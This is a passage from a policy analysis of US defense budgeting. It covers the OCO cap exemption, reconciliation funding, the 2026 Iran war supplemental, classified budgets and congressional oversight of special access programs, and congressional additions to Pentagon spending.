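| 2004 | 90.8 | 2014 | 84.9 |
| 2005 | 75.6 | 2015 | 63.0 |
| 2006 | 115.8 | 2016 | 58.9 |
| 2007 | 166.3 | 2017 | 82.5 |
| 2008 | 186.9 | 2018 | 65.2 |
| 2009 | 145.7 | 2019 | 68.8 |
| 2010 | 162.4 | Total | 1,835.0 |

These sums made up about 17 percent of DoD's discretionary budget over the whole period and 28 percent in 2008.

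### An exemption from the 2011 caps

In August 2011 Congress passed the Budget Control Act as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit. The act set separate yearly caps on defense and nondefense spending through fiscal 2021. If Congress exceeded a cap, a procedure called sequestration would cancel the excess, mostly through across-the-board cuts.

The caps did not restrict money that Congress and the president designated for Overseas Contingency Operations (OCO), the Obama administration's name for the operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. The act also did not limit how much they could designate. A dollar for ship repair therefore counted toward the cap if it was in the base budget but not if it was in the OCO budget.

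Both branches made use of this. In 2017 the Trump administration asked for an extra $26 billion for the base budget and $5 billion for OCO. Congress provided about half the total and labeled all of it OCO. In February 2018 Congress raised the caps a few days before DoD submitted its fiscal 2019 budget, which included $89 billion for OCO. Although nothing had changed in the wars that week, DoD amended the request the same day to move $20 billion of that into the base budget, which now had room under the cap.

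The fiscal 2020 request took the practice furthest. The defense cap for that year was $576.2 billion, and the administration wanted $750 billion.

| Part of the request | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Base budget, at the cap | 576.2 |
| OCO: direct war costs | 25.4 |
| OCO: overseas and other costs that would outlast the fighting | 41.3 |
| OCO: ordinary base-budget costs | 97.9 |
| Emergency money, mostly for border barriers | 9.2 |
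| Total | 750.0 |

If the $97.9 billion of ordinary costs had been in the base budget, the request would have come to $674.1 billion, about 17 percent over the cap. DoD explained in its budget documents that it had put these costs in OCO to comply with the caps. Russell Vought, then acting White House budget director, argued that Democrats would otherwise demand more social spending in return for defense money. Adam Smith, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, called the proposal "fake OCO".

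Congress instead raised the defense cap by $90.3 billion, to $666.5 billion, and set a target of $71.5 billion for defense OCO. The total was $738 billion, $12 billion less than the administration had sought. Congress also raised the nondefense cap by $78.3 billion, so the administration got most of the defense money it wanted through the trade Vought had hoped to avoid.

### Did the exemption ruin the caps?

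A budget cap forces officials to choose what to fund. The Congressional Budget Office gives the example of an Army that would normally pay to train and maintain a tank unit before repairing buildings. If OCO money covers the tank unit, the Army can also afford the repairs without deciding whether they are worth the cost. Mick Mulvaney, Trump's budget director, called OCO a "slush fund", but his own office drew up the fiscal 2020 request.

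Defenders of OCO replied that the caps were a bad rule and that the exemption was a safety valve. Sequestration would have cut useful and wasteful programs alike. Former Defense Secretary Jim Mattis said that DoD could not have sustained its 2018 strategy under the original caps for fiscal 2020 and 2021. Some also argue that a separate war budget keeps readiness from competing with war costs for money. They point to Vietnam, where they believe that moving war costs into the base budget led DoD to take trained troops and munitions from Europe.

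The defenders may well be right that the caps were too low, but Congress could raise them by law and did so repeatedly. Doing so required members to state how much more they wanted and agree on what to give in exchange. OCO let them avoid much of that argument. Still, the exemption did not destroy the caps. DoD and Congress openly moved about $2 billion in costs from the base budget into OCO in 2015 and about $19 billion in 2017, and members would hardly have bargained so hard over caps that had no effect.

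OCO also funded a much larger amount of ordinary spending that carried no such label. The Congressional Budget Office counted OCO money as "enduring" if it paid for activities that would continue without a war, paid for equipment or facilities that would keep needing funds, or was expressly designated for base-budget costs. By that definition, enduring funding averaged $53 billion a year from 2006 through 2018, in 2019 dollars.

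By the same figures, enduring costs in OCO averaged about $57 billion a year from 2006 through 2011, before the caps, and about $51 billion from 2012 through 2018, under them. But as the wars shrank, their share of OCO money rose from about 30 percent to 58 percent. The caps probably did more to keep these costs in OCO after most of the troops had left than to push them there in the first place.

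The estimate is rough because the analysts sorted whole categories of spending. For example, they counted all money for equipment "reset" and readiness as enduring, although some of it repaired damage from the wars. That category accounts for $287 billion of the $738 billion in enduring costs they found through 2019. By DoD's own figures, only $235 billion, or 13 percent, of its $1.8 trillion in war-related appropriations since 2001 was outside "war funds".

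### After OCO

The caps expired after fiscal 2021, and DoD stopped using OCO as a separate category in fiscal 2022. Funding for overseas operations returned to the regular accounts, where it had to compete with other needs but was also harder to identify. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense authorization act for that year did not list contingency operations in separate tables. A report on the legislation encouraged DoD's comptroller to show direct and enduring war costs separately in the next request.

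For fiscal 1997, Congress set up a transfer fund inside the regular defense bill for operations in places such as Bosnia, so that their costs competed with other defense spending but remained visible. DoD moved money from the fund to its ordinary accounts as needed and had to document the use. By 2002 the costs had become predictable enough to go into the base budget. Such a fund works best for a steady peacekeeping mission. It would be too small for the start of a large war, which would still need a supplemental.

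### Reconciliation takes over the job

In 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to fund defense without Democratic votes in the Senate, which often had to be won by agreeing to more domestic spending. The law of July 4, 2025 provided $156.2 billion for defense, including $3.9 billion for nuclear weapons work at the Energy Department, and made DoD's share available through fiscal 2029. Vought, back as budget director, called the method a "paradigm shift" that allowed "a Republican-only strategy", according to *Trump, Congress and the battle for the defence budget* (2026), an analysis by Australia's United States Studies Centre. He had tried to use OCO for much the same purpose in 2019.

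The law also let DoD present a larger budget than it had requested through the regular bill. DoD included $113.3 billion of the reconciliation money in its fiscal 2026 total and called it "FY2026 Mandatory" funding. The Congressional Research Service found that DoD's December 2025 financial report correctly described the law as a fiscal 2025 appropriation that DoD could use over several years.

The law binds DoD to broad purposes, such as shipbuilding and missile defense, and to the 2029 deadline. But it came without the usual committee reports and joint explanatory statement. Lawmakers sent tables to DoD in July 2025 and asked dozens of senior officials to promise to follow them. The tables were not law, and DoD had less reason than usual to follow them because it already had several years' money.

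DoD missed several deadlines for a spending plan. In October 2025 it submitted a classified plan that reportedly covered only $90 billion. An unclassified plan followed in February 2026 and suggested that DoD would commit all of the money in fiscal 2026, although Congress had meant the money to supplement five years of regular budgets. DoD committed it much more slowly than the February plan suggested.

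### The $350 billion request for fiscal 2027

The administration asked for far more through reconciliation the second time, seeking $350 billion of the roughly $1.5 trillion it wanted for defense in fiscal 2027. According to MeriTalk, the $350 billion included $113.1 billion for the defense industrial base, $53.6 billion to expand drone production, $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and about $17 billion for Golden Dome.

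Appropriators in both chambers objected to the approach. The House committee called it "risky and uncoordinated" and wanted recurring purchases to stay in the annual bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee singled out a request for $43.4 billion in one-time money to start multiyear munitions contracts, which it called "at best, a contradiction in terms". Manufacturers need to expect steady orders before they invest in a bigger factory, and a single appropriation does not guarantee them. The Senate committee also warned that a continuing resolution extends regular appropriations but not reconciliation money.

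The appropriators have their own power at stake, because the Armed Services committees write the defense part of a reconciliation bill. But events in 2026 supported the appropriators' warning about continuing resolutions. The administration had requested only about $400 million for Golden Dome in the regular budget. In September the general in charge of the program warned that work could stop in October without more money, according to Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026). The International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that the White House later asked for $5 billion for Golden Dome as an exception in the next stopgap, along with more than $21 billion for two submarine programs.

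By early December the $350 billion request had almost no chance of approval. Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* that Hegseth had called that sum the minimum DoD needed. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the bill was "not going to happen" and suggested a version with about $100 billion for defense (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*). Senator Chris Coons saw "no path forward" even for a smaller bill (Defense Daily's *No Path To Defense Reconciliation, Including GOP’s $350 Billion, Coons Says*).

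In September, DoD's comptroller, Jules Hurst, had said that as a fallback DoD would ask the appropriators to fit its most urgent items into the regular bill and would cut other programs or delay them until fiscal 2028. DoD would then have to enter, late, the competition for money it had tried to avoid. Congress had enacted none of its 12 annual spending bills by November 30.

### What was in the $87.6 billion request

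The administration sent Congress its Iran war supplemental on June 24, 2026, nearly four months after the strikes began. Lawmakers had been pressing for it, and the Navy's top officer had warned in May that, without more money, he would have to start changing training plans in July.

Of the $87.6 billion requested, $67.1 billion was for DoD, listed in ten lines with little explanation. *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), by the Washington research institute CSIS, estimated how much of each line was due to the war.

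| DoD line | Requested, $ billion | War costs (CSIS estimate), $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | 21.0 | 7.6 |
| Operational costs | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Classified programs | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Cybersecurity and autonomy | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Airborne target tracking and space data network | 4.0 | 0 |
| Drones | 2.4 | 0 |
| Readiness | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Fuel | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Administration priorities" | 1.2 | 0 |
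| National Guard | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Total | 67.1 | 30.0 |

Including some costs at other agencies, CSIS estimated war costs at $32.7 billion, or 37 percent of the whole request. This estimate is not fully independent of the administration's, because Vought had told Congress that the war had cost about $30 billion and the analysts divided up the DoD lines so that their total would match his figure. The munitions line is the most uncertain. If all $21 billion of it replaced weapons used against Iran, the war's share would rise to slightly more than half, but the analysts had reason to think DoD was also buying weapons for other theaters, such as the Pacific.

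Other parts of the request had nothing to do with the war. The administration included $11.1 billion for agriculture, $1 billion to renovate Penn Station in New York, $1 billion for civilian pension plans and $600 million for maintaining government buildings, including elevator repairs. Budget watchers call such items "Christmas ornaments" because agencies hang them on a bill they expect Congress to pass. Patty Murray also objected to the defense money, pointing out that DoD still had more than $100 billion unspent from the 2025 reconciliation law, according to Breaking Defense's *White House sends $87.6B supplemental to Congress, with $67B for defense*. That law set broad purposes for the money, so DoD could not simply have used it for fuel and wages, but some of the new request was for drones and other future weapons.

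The administration also left out the cost of repairing war damage to American bases in the Middle East, which CSIS put at between $4 billion and $9.4 billion. The omission is defensible because DoD had not decided which bases to rebuild, but it meant that members could not tell from the request what the war would eventually cost. Even DoD's November estimate of $48.3 billion did not cover all the damage, according to Hindustan Times. DoD will have to request the rest in another supplemental or find it in the base budget.

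## Secret budgets

DoD's third-largest line in the Iran war request of June 2026 was $12.1 billion for "classified programs". The public learned very little beyond the amount, so outsiders cannot check CSIS's estimate that only about $1 billion of it was for the war, or judge whether the rest was for a real emergency.

Some members of Congress can find out what such a budget line pays for. The number who can do so depends on how the government has hidden the program.

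### Four ways to hide money

In the mildest kind of budget secrecy, a government publishes a total but keeps its parts secret. The US government, for example, announces each year how much Congress provided for national intelligence, but not how much went to the CIA.

A budget line can also carry a code name that hides what the money is for. In 1985 a DoD budget document listed a line called "Aurora", with about $80 million for one year and about $2.3 billion for the next. Readers could still infer from the increase that DoD was planning something large. Aviation writers spent years looking for a secret spy plane of that name. Ben Rich, who had run Lockheed's secret aircraft division, later wrote that Aurora was only a code name for funding the competition to build the B-2 bomber.

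Another method is to put one agency's money in another agency's account. The CIA Act of 1949 lets the CIA receive money from other agencies despite the usual limits on transfers, and much of its budget has traditionally passed through DoD. A published table can therefore show a sum for Air Force equipment that the Air Force never spends.

The strictest secrecy covers a program's existence. DoD protects its most sensitive weapons and operations through special access programs, which restrict access more tightly than their classification level alone requires. Officials may admit that an "acknowledged" program exists while keeping its details secret, but they may not confirm an "unacknowledged" one to anyone without access. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, gives Timber Wind, a project to develop a nuclear-powered rocket, as a past example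 of an unacknowledged program. Because these programs still need money, officials must also disguise their funding under a code name, a vague heading or another agency's account.

Analysts estimate the secret share of a budget from the figures DoD publishes, which include the total for each procurement account and the amounts for most lines within it. They add up the lines labeled as classified or identified only by code names, then add any gap between the account's total and the sum of its listed lines. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, used this approach in the late 2000s and put the classified share of Air Force procurement at roughly two-fifths. That old, approximate figure overstates the Air Force's own secret purchases, because some of the money belongs to intelligence agencies, but it also leaves out any secret spending listed under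 an innocuous name.

### How a secret annex becomes law

Congress records its secret amounts in classified annexes to its defense and intelligence bills. An annex usually contains tables of amounts and the committees' instructions and comments. These instructions bind an agency only if Congress incorporates them into the act by reference, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* explains. The same rule applied to the open report in the Navy fighter dispute.

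Congress regularly gives part of the intelligence annex the force of law. Section 102 of almost every annual intelligence authorization act sets the authorized amounts and staff levels at those in a classified schedule, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. The public cannot read this schedule. Robert Litt, then the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), argued in an exchange published by the Federation of American Scientists that the rest of the annex is not law. Agencies ordinarily follow it out of respect for Congress, as they do with public committee reports.

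Litt's distinction is correct, but a good deal of law still remains secret. Every intelligence authorization since the first, for fiscal 1978, has included secret provisions, which can set policy as well as spending amounts. After President Obama suggested in 2013 that the CIA's drone program could move to DoD, Senator Dianne Feinstein put a classified amendment in a spending bill to discourage the move, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For fiscal 2004, Congress ended Total Information Awareness, a project to search personal data for signs of terrorism, and provided for a replacement that the public act described only by reference to the classified annex.

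A secret budget line can bind DoD as much as an open one, because the committees' limits on moving money can also apply to lines in the classified annexes. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), DoD's comptroller leads budget reviews of special access programs and issues the instructions for reprogramming their money. Only a few people can notice a breach, though, because reporters and losing contractors can't compare secret budget tables as they can open ones.

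### Who may see a special access program

Congress wrote section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code to give the defense committees cost figures for each special access program. It required an annual report with each program's actual cost in every past year, its estimated total cost, and estimates for the current year, the budget year and the following four years. Another annual report had to justify each new program and identify existing ones with similar technology or missions, which would help members spot duplication. DoD may not start a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the committees.

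According to a note in the Code, the requirement for the two annual reports ended on December 31, 2021. The note does not mention the 30-day wait, and DoD's current rules still assign officials to prepare any reports to Congress that the law requires. Without the annual reports, the committees would have to get the same history from the budget material they request each year.

The Secretary of Defense can waive parts of the reports, case by case, if including the information would harm national security, but must then give the information and the reasons for the waiver to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. Officials call programs with such waivers "waived" programs. The table summarizes the access rules in the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024).

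| Person | Ordinary special access program | Waived program |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and senior minority member of a defense or intelligence committee | Yes, within the committee's jurisdiction | Yes, within the committee's jurisdiction |
| Other members of those committees | Yes, within the committee's jurisdiction | Only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
| Other members of Congress | Only with DoD's approval | Only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
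| Committee staff | One professional staff member for each party, plus staff directors | Staff directors and one security manager |
| A member's personal staff | No | No |

The intelligence committees see only the programs that DoD has designated as intelligence or intelligence-related. The Federation of American Scientists counted eight members of Congress who could learn of a waived program. The statute also lists the defense appropriations subcommittees, which could bring the number to twelve if a different person held each post. Either way, more than 500 members vote on funding for a program they cannot access.

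A member outside these committees who wants access to an ordinary special access program needs approval from DoD's special access office, which first consults the heads of the defense committees in the member's chamber. If one of them objects, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides. In either case, the department whose budget the member wants to examine makes the final decision on access.

To read the classified annex to an intelligence bill, a House member must have signed the oath of secrecy in the House rules, arrange a visit with the intelligence committee and read the annex in its secure rooms. The committee may also ask for a nondisclosure agreement. The member cannot bring an ordinary aide to explain a table, or tell voters which amount led to a no vote. A busy member who does not sit on the committee has little to gain from the visit.

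Congress has tried to close two ways around these rules. The first is to protect a program with "alternative compensatory control measures", extra access restrictions that stop short of making it a special access program. Section 119a applies similar reporting requirements and a similar 30-day wait to these measures. DoD can skip the wait to prevent exceptionally grave harm, but must then notify the committees within ten days. The second is to cut off the defense committees' access to classified programs. According to PolicyRisk's copy of the Code, the section forbids the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to end any such access that the committees had when the fiscal 2022 authorization act became law.

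Another section of the U.S. Code forbids federal bodies outside the usual reporting laws to commit or spend any money on a special access program until they have briefed congressional leaders. Section 119 prohibits DoD from starting a program without notice but does not mention money. Extending the funding ban to DoD would make an unreported program much riskier for the officials who sign its contracts, because by GAO's reasoning they would be violating the Antideficiency Act.

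### The two intelligence totals

The government reports intelligence spending as two sums. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA and other work that serves national policymakers. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending* (2019), six intelligence organizations draw on both programs.

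Since 2007 a law has required the Director of National Intelligence to publish the national intelligence budget total within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service notes that no statute requires DoD to publish the military intelligence total, but that DoD has released figures going back to 2007. The figures below are not adjusted for inflation, and those for the years through 2025 come from ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*.

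| Fiscal year | National program, $ billion | Military program, $ billion | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 63.5 |
| 2010 | 53.1 | 27.0 | 80.1 |
| 2013 | 49.0 | 18.6 | 67.6 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026 | 78.1 | 30.9 | 109.0 |
| 2027, requested | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

In the latest disclosed budgets, for fiscal year 2026, Congress gave national intelligence $78.1 billion, $3.8 billion less than requested (ExecutiveGov, *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*). It gave the Military Intelligence Program $31 billion, $2.7 billion less than requested (ExecutiveGov, *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*).

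The best-known figure in this series is $52.6 billion, the national program's request for fiscal 2013. The government had already disclosed that total when The Washington Post published the budget in August 2013, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. The leak revealed how the agencies would divide the money, including $14.7 billion for the CIA and $10.8 billion for the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. Congress provided $52.7 billion, and sequestration reduced that to $49.0 billion.

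The disclosure laws do not require separate appropriation accounts for intelligence. The House Armed Services Committee included language in its report on the fiscal 2014 defense authorization bill to bar DoD from creating a separate account for the national program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trends in Intelligence Spending, and More from CRS*. Such an account would have reduced the need to hide intelligence money among DoD's other purchases, and it would probably have weakened the committee's influence over that money.

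### Whether the totals help adversaries

Before 2007, officials usually argued that disclosing even the total intelligence budget could do harm. CIA Director George Tenet released the total for fiscal 1997 after the Federation of American Scientists sued, and then released the fiscal 1998 total of $26.7 billion. He refused to release the next one, arguing in court that a series of totals would reveal changes in spending that a foreign intelligence service could combine with other information to detect a new program. The judge accepted his argument.

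Tenet was right that a series of budget figures reveals more than a single number, as the Aurora line had shown. But a change in a large total has many possible causes. The drop in 2013 came from sequestration, which was public knowledge. The military intelligence request for fiscal 2027 could reveal more because it was 49 percent above the previous year's. A foreign analyst can infer from it that DoD wants a major expansion of military intelligence, but not whether the money would buy satellites, drones or computers. The same administration was openly seeking about $1.5 trillion for defense, so the expansion would hardly have been a surprise.

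The Department of War concluded in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* that publishing the $50 billion figure "does not jeopardize any classified activities". That judgment deserves some weight because no statute required the department to publish the number. It is not proof, because the government might also keep secret any harm from earlier releases. Still, those who want to hide the totals again would need at least one plausible account of how two decades of published totals helped an adversary.

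Officials also feared that releasing the total would lead to demands for its parts. People have made those demands, but ODNI still discloses only the total and appropriations that were never classified, a position it repeated in *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). Releasing the totals therefore appears to have done little damage. It also does little to help Congress control the money, because a total can look reasonable while an agency funded from it wastes billions.

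### The Statement and Account Clause

The US Constitution requires an account of "all public Money" to be "published from time to time". Critics of secret budgets argue that an account that leaves out the CIA does not cover "all" public money, and that a figure only a few committee members can read is not "published".

Defenders of secret budgets rely on the phrase "from time to time" in the Constitution's requirement to publish accounts of public money. The framers considered requiring an annual account but adopted Madison's looser wording instead. George Mason, who disliked the change, told Virginia's ratifying convention that its supporters had said some matters might require secrecy. Early Congresses also acted as if they could keep some spending secret. From 1790 they let the president account for some diplomatic spending without disclosing what the money had bought, and in 1811 they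 passed a secret act that provided $100,000 for taking possession of Florida. Congress did not publish the act until 1818.

This history supports delaying publication better than it supports permanent secrecy. The Florida act eventually appeared in print, whereas the government has never published full accounts for most of the CIA's history. The history also doesn't settle whether officials may put one agency's money in another's account. Leaving out a sum makes an account incomplete, but reporting CIA money as Air Force equipment makes it false, which is harder to reconcile with a clause meant to let citizens see where their money went.

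The courts have not decided whether secret budgets are constitutional. William Richardson, a taxpayer, sued to obtain the CIA's accounts and challenged the part of the CIA Act of 1949 that lets the agency's director certify spending without giving details. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he had no standing because every other citizen shared his complaint. Chief Justice Warren Burger acknowledged that perhaps nobody could bring such a case, and thought this supported leaving the matter to Congress and the voters. A federal appeals court took much the same view in *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), when a researcher sought details of the agency's legal bills.

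The problem with Burger's answer is that it relies on voters to enforce a right to information they haven't seen. Congress can enforce that right, and did so in part in 2007 by requiring disclosure of the total national intelligence budget. But the members with the best access to secret budgets have the most to lose from sharing that access, because their knowledge gives them influence that other members lack.

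### The Manhattan Project

The United States had spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb by the end of the Second World War, and almost nobody in Congress knew. The project began with money that the president and the Army already controlled. As the factories grew, Congress approved the Army's requests for more money under two broad budget headings, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production".

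In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two advisers told the House Speaker, Sam Rayburn, and the leaders of both parties in the House about the Manhattan Project. They briefed a few Senate leaders in June. The leaders agreed to get the funding approved without public questions. Senator Harry Truman, who ran an inquiry into wartime waste, had already asked about a mysterious plant in Washington State in 1943. Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and Truman did. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

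Some members of the House Appropriations Committee were more persistent. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican, wanted to know what the Army was building with so much money. In May 1945 the Army took him and four colleagues to see its plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, long after the decisions about what to build had been made.

Supporters of secret budgets often cite the Manhattan Project because it delivered a weapon in time to affect the war, and a public debate over a $2 billion budget line would have alerted Germany. This is a strong argument for hiding the project's purpose from the public, but a weaker one for telling so few members of Congress, since the leaders who were briefed kept the secret. Soviet agents inside the project were sending its designs to Moscow, so the Soviet government knew more about the bomb than all but a handful of the legislators funding it. Secret budgeting continued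 after the war, and British ministers later hid Chevaline, an upgrade of their nuclear missiles, from Parliament for years.

### The reconnaissance office's building and reserves

The National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates American spy satellites. The government did not admit that the office existed until 1992, three decades after its creation. Two discoveries soon afterwards showed how secrecy from the public can weaken control even by members of Congress who have access to the classified information.

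In August 1994 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee announced that the National Reconnaissance Office was building a headquarters near Dulles airport in Virginia for more than $300 million, and that it had not properly told them the full cost. Rockwell, a defense contractor, had served as the cover for the construction. The office replied that it had given Congress information about the project. A joint review by DoD and the CIA found no intent to mislead, but concluded that the office had not followed normal budget practice. It had spread the cost through its general budget instead of giving the building its own line, so the committee had access to the figures but no single amount to question.

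The following year, congressional investigators found that the office had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent money. By the spring of 1996, estimates had reached nearly $4 billion. Satellites take years to build, and managers had requested money before they needed it, then kept what was left when schedules slipped. Secret programs held separate reserves, and the office's leaders did not have a reliable total. The Defense Secretary and the CIA director removed the office's director and his deputy in February 1996.

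An ordinary agency would have found it harder to build up such a reserve. Outsiders can look up DoD's unspent balances, and an analyst who saw a satellite account's balance growing each year would have asked why Congress kept adding to it. Only the intelligence and defense committees could ask that about the reconnaissance office, and for several years they failed to. They did eventually discover the reserve, which counts in favor of secret oversight, but its size by then is strong evidence against relying on such oversight.

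### Sentinel money and a classified aircraft project

Secrecy causes a different problem when money moves from an open program to a hidden one. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that DoD had moved $934 million from Sentinel, the Air Force's delayed and over-budget replacement for its land-based nuclear missiles, to an unnamed classified project. The newspaper linked the money to the conversion of a Boeing 747 that Qatar had given the United States for use as Air Force One, and reported that Air Force officials had privately acknowledged the link. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink had told Congress that the conversion would probably cost less than $400 million.

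The reported connection is plausible, but it depends on unnamed officials, and the amount neither confirms it nor rules it out. A $934 million transfer could cover a $400 million conversion along with other secret work, or the conversion could cost much more than Meink estimated. Taking the money from a missile program also has an innocent explanation, because a delayed program cannot always spend its funds on schedule.

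If both programs were open, a reprogramming request would let members decide whether the money was better spent on the second program than on the first. Here the public could see that Sentinel had lost money but not which program had received it. If the project was waived, most members of the defense committees could not have compared the two uses either. Converting a presidential aircraft involves communications and defenses that deserve secrecy, but it is hard to see why the total price does. DoD already publishes the cost of secret intelligence work as a single sum, and it could do the same for the money it moves each year from open programs to classified ones.

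## When Congress funds weapons the military did not request

Congress also uses its control of appropriations to make DoD buy more. Every year it adds money for weapons that the president's budget left out, and sometimes for weapons that a service has tried to stop buying. Critics usually blame members who want jobs for their districts. Defenders answer that the services make mistakes and that Congress's role is to correct them.

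### What counts as an addition

An addition is money that Congress puts into a budget line beyond what the president requested, which may have been nothing. It is labeled a "program increase" in the funding tables.

Additions resemble earmarks, but Congress treats the two differently. Under House and Senate rules, an earmark is money that a member seeks for a particular recipient or place outside the usual competition. The member must sign the request and disclaim any financial interest in it. A defense addition normally names a technology instead of a recipient, so its sponsor can stay anonymous, even if few companies make that technology. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, therefore calls additions "backdoor earmarks". In fiscal 2026, additions totaled more than twice the $15.5 billion in nondefense earmarks, according to The Fiscal Times' *Congress Added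 $34 Billion in ‘Backdoor Earmarks’ for the Pentagon* (2026).

Congress sometimes overrules the president by funding items that the military wants but the president's budget left out. A law requires the service chiefs and combatant commanders to send Congress a yearly list of these items, called unfunded priorities, which they would have recommended if more money had been available.

A retirement ban stops a service from disposing of equipment it already has. In 2014 the Air Force proposed retiring the A-10, a slow aircraft that attacks targets close to friendly troops, and Congress barred it from spending money to do so. If a ban comes without funding, the service must keep paying for crews and repairs with money it had hoped to use elsewhere.

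Congress can also add money for a program and order the service to continue it. DoD requested no fiscal 2027 money for a set of missile-warning satellites in polar orbit. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House Armed Services Committee's authorization bill would require the Air Force Secretary to "continue, maintain, and execute" the program. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that the Senate's draft appropriation includes $520 million for it.

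### How the tables pay for additions

Suppose DoD requests $30 million for the Army's drone navigation research, and a member of Congress wants $6 million more for a jam-resistant antenna. If the appropriators agree, their funding table lists $36 million for the line, with a note explaining the increase. Because their total is fixed, they take $6 million from another line and give a reason for the cut. A common reason is "early to need", which means DoD could not use the money well that year. In their fiscal 2027 bill, House appropriators gave that reason for cutting funding for the Army's new XM30 combat vehicle from the roughly $840 million requested to $320 million.

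Cutting a program's funding can be sound budgeting when the program is running late. But appropriators who need room in the budget for additions have a motive to judge other programs late.

Taxpayers for Common Sense's *TCS Report Reveals $34 Billion in Backdoor Earmarks* (2026) counted 1,090 additions to the procurement and research accounts in the fiscal 2026 act, worth $33.97 billion. The sum was about 60 percent higher than in fiscal 2024, although the number of additions grew by only 1.6 percent. Research accounts received 924 additions, worth $13.7 billion, and procurement accounts received 166, worth $20.3 billion. Three-quarters of the additions, and about half of the money, went to projects for which DoD had requested no funding.

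The act was only $8.4 billion above the request. Taxpayers for Common Sense found that appropriators therefore paid for most of the additions by cutting programs DoD had requested, including some that support readiness. They also left most of DoD's late requests unfunded. Breaking Defense's *FY26 defense bill boosts budget by $8B* (2026) reports that DoD identified more than $50 billion in further needs after submitting its budget, partly because of errors in counting on reconciliation money.

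The military or the administration wanted some of the additions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, a summary of the final act, reports that Congress provided $9.4 billion for unfunded requirements of the services and commands and $7.5 billion for late requests from the administration. Together these equal about half of the $34 billion, though some of the money may have gone to accounts that the watchdog group did not count.

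The longer-term trend is less certain. The group puts additions since fiscal 2022 at more than $134 billion, but its totals for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 add up to only about $70 billion. Roll Call reported 996 unrequested additions worth $12.2 billion in fiscal 2023. That would leave more than $50 billion for fiscal 2022 alone, so the group probably used a broader definition for the earlier years.

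### The $92 billion of increases in the 2027 draft

In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee reported adding nearly $92 billion above the regular request in areas such as munitions, drones and shipbuilding, though its total was $25 million below the request.

| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| President's regular request | 1,072.728 |
| Increases in the chosen areas | +91.959 |
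| Cuts elsewhere that the total implies | −91.985 |
| Committee's total | 1,072.703 |

The committee had to cut about as much as it added. The largest known cut was to Navy shipbuilding, which would lose about $18.5 billion of a $60.1 billion request, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Cuts Navy Shipbuilding and Battleship Funds* (2026), a summary of trade press reports. That cut included the whole $1 billion for early purchases for a new battleship, which the committee called "early to need". The committee also lists shipbuilding among the areas it increased, because it added money for some items, such as a second destroyer, while cutting more from others.

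Part of the shipbuilding cut only postpones a cost. The committee would free money for missiles by paying part of the price of two attack submarines, a frigate and several other vessels now and leaving the rest to later years. The Navy would still get the ships, but future Congresses would have less freedom to spend on anything else.

Most of the increases fund things that DoD had asked for. The committee measured them against the regular request alone, but nearly $69 billion of what it funded had been in DoD's separate reconciliation request. If the $92 billion includes all of that, DoD did not seek the remaining $23 billion or so in either request. The draft is therefore better evidence of a dispute over which bill should fund missiles than of a rush to buy unwanted weapons.

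None of these sums is final. Beinart (2026) reports in *Coons* that in late November Senator Chris Coons expected the final defense total to be closer to $1 trillion. That would leave less room for additions.

### Members buying jobs

The Abrams tank is the standard example. In 2012 the Army wanted to pause upgrades at the tank plant in Lima, Ohio, for several years and resume with a newer version. General Ray Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, told Congress that the Army did not need more tanks in the meantime. The Associated Press reported in 2013 that Congress had nevertheless provided nearly half a billion dollars over two years, with strong support from Ohio members of both parties. Congress added another $90 million for fiscal 2014, according to *Watchdog Group Uncovers $7 Billion in Earmarks in Defense Appropriations* (Williams, 2014).

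Supporters of the funding argued that a plant cannot easily stop and restart production, because skilled welders find other work, small suppliers close, and the Army must pay to replace them. The worry was reasonable, since the Army later ordered many upgraded tanks from Lima. But members of Congress funded new tanks rather than a cheaper way to keep a few hundred workers in practice, and nobody has shown that a pause would have cost more than the tanks.

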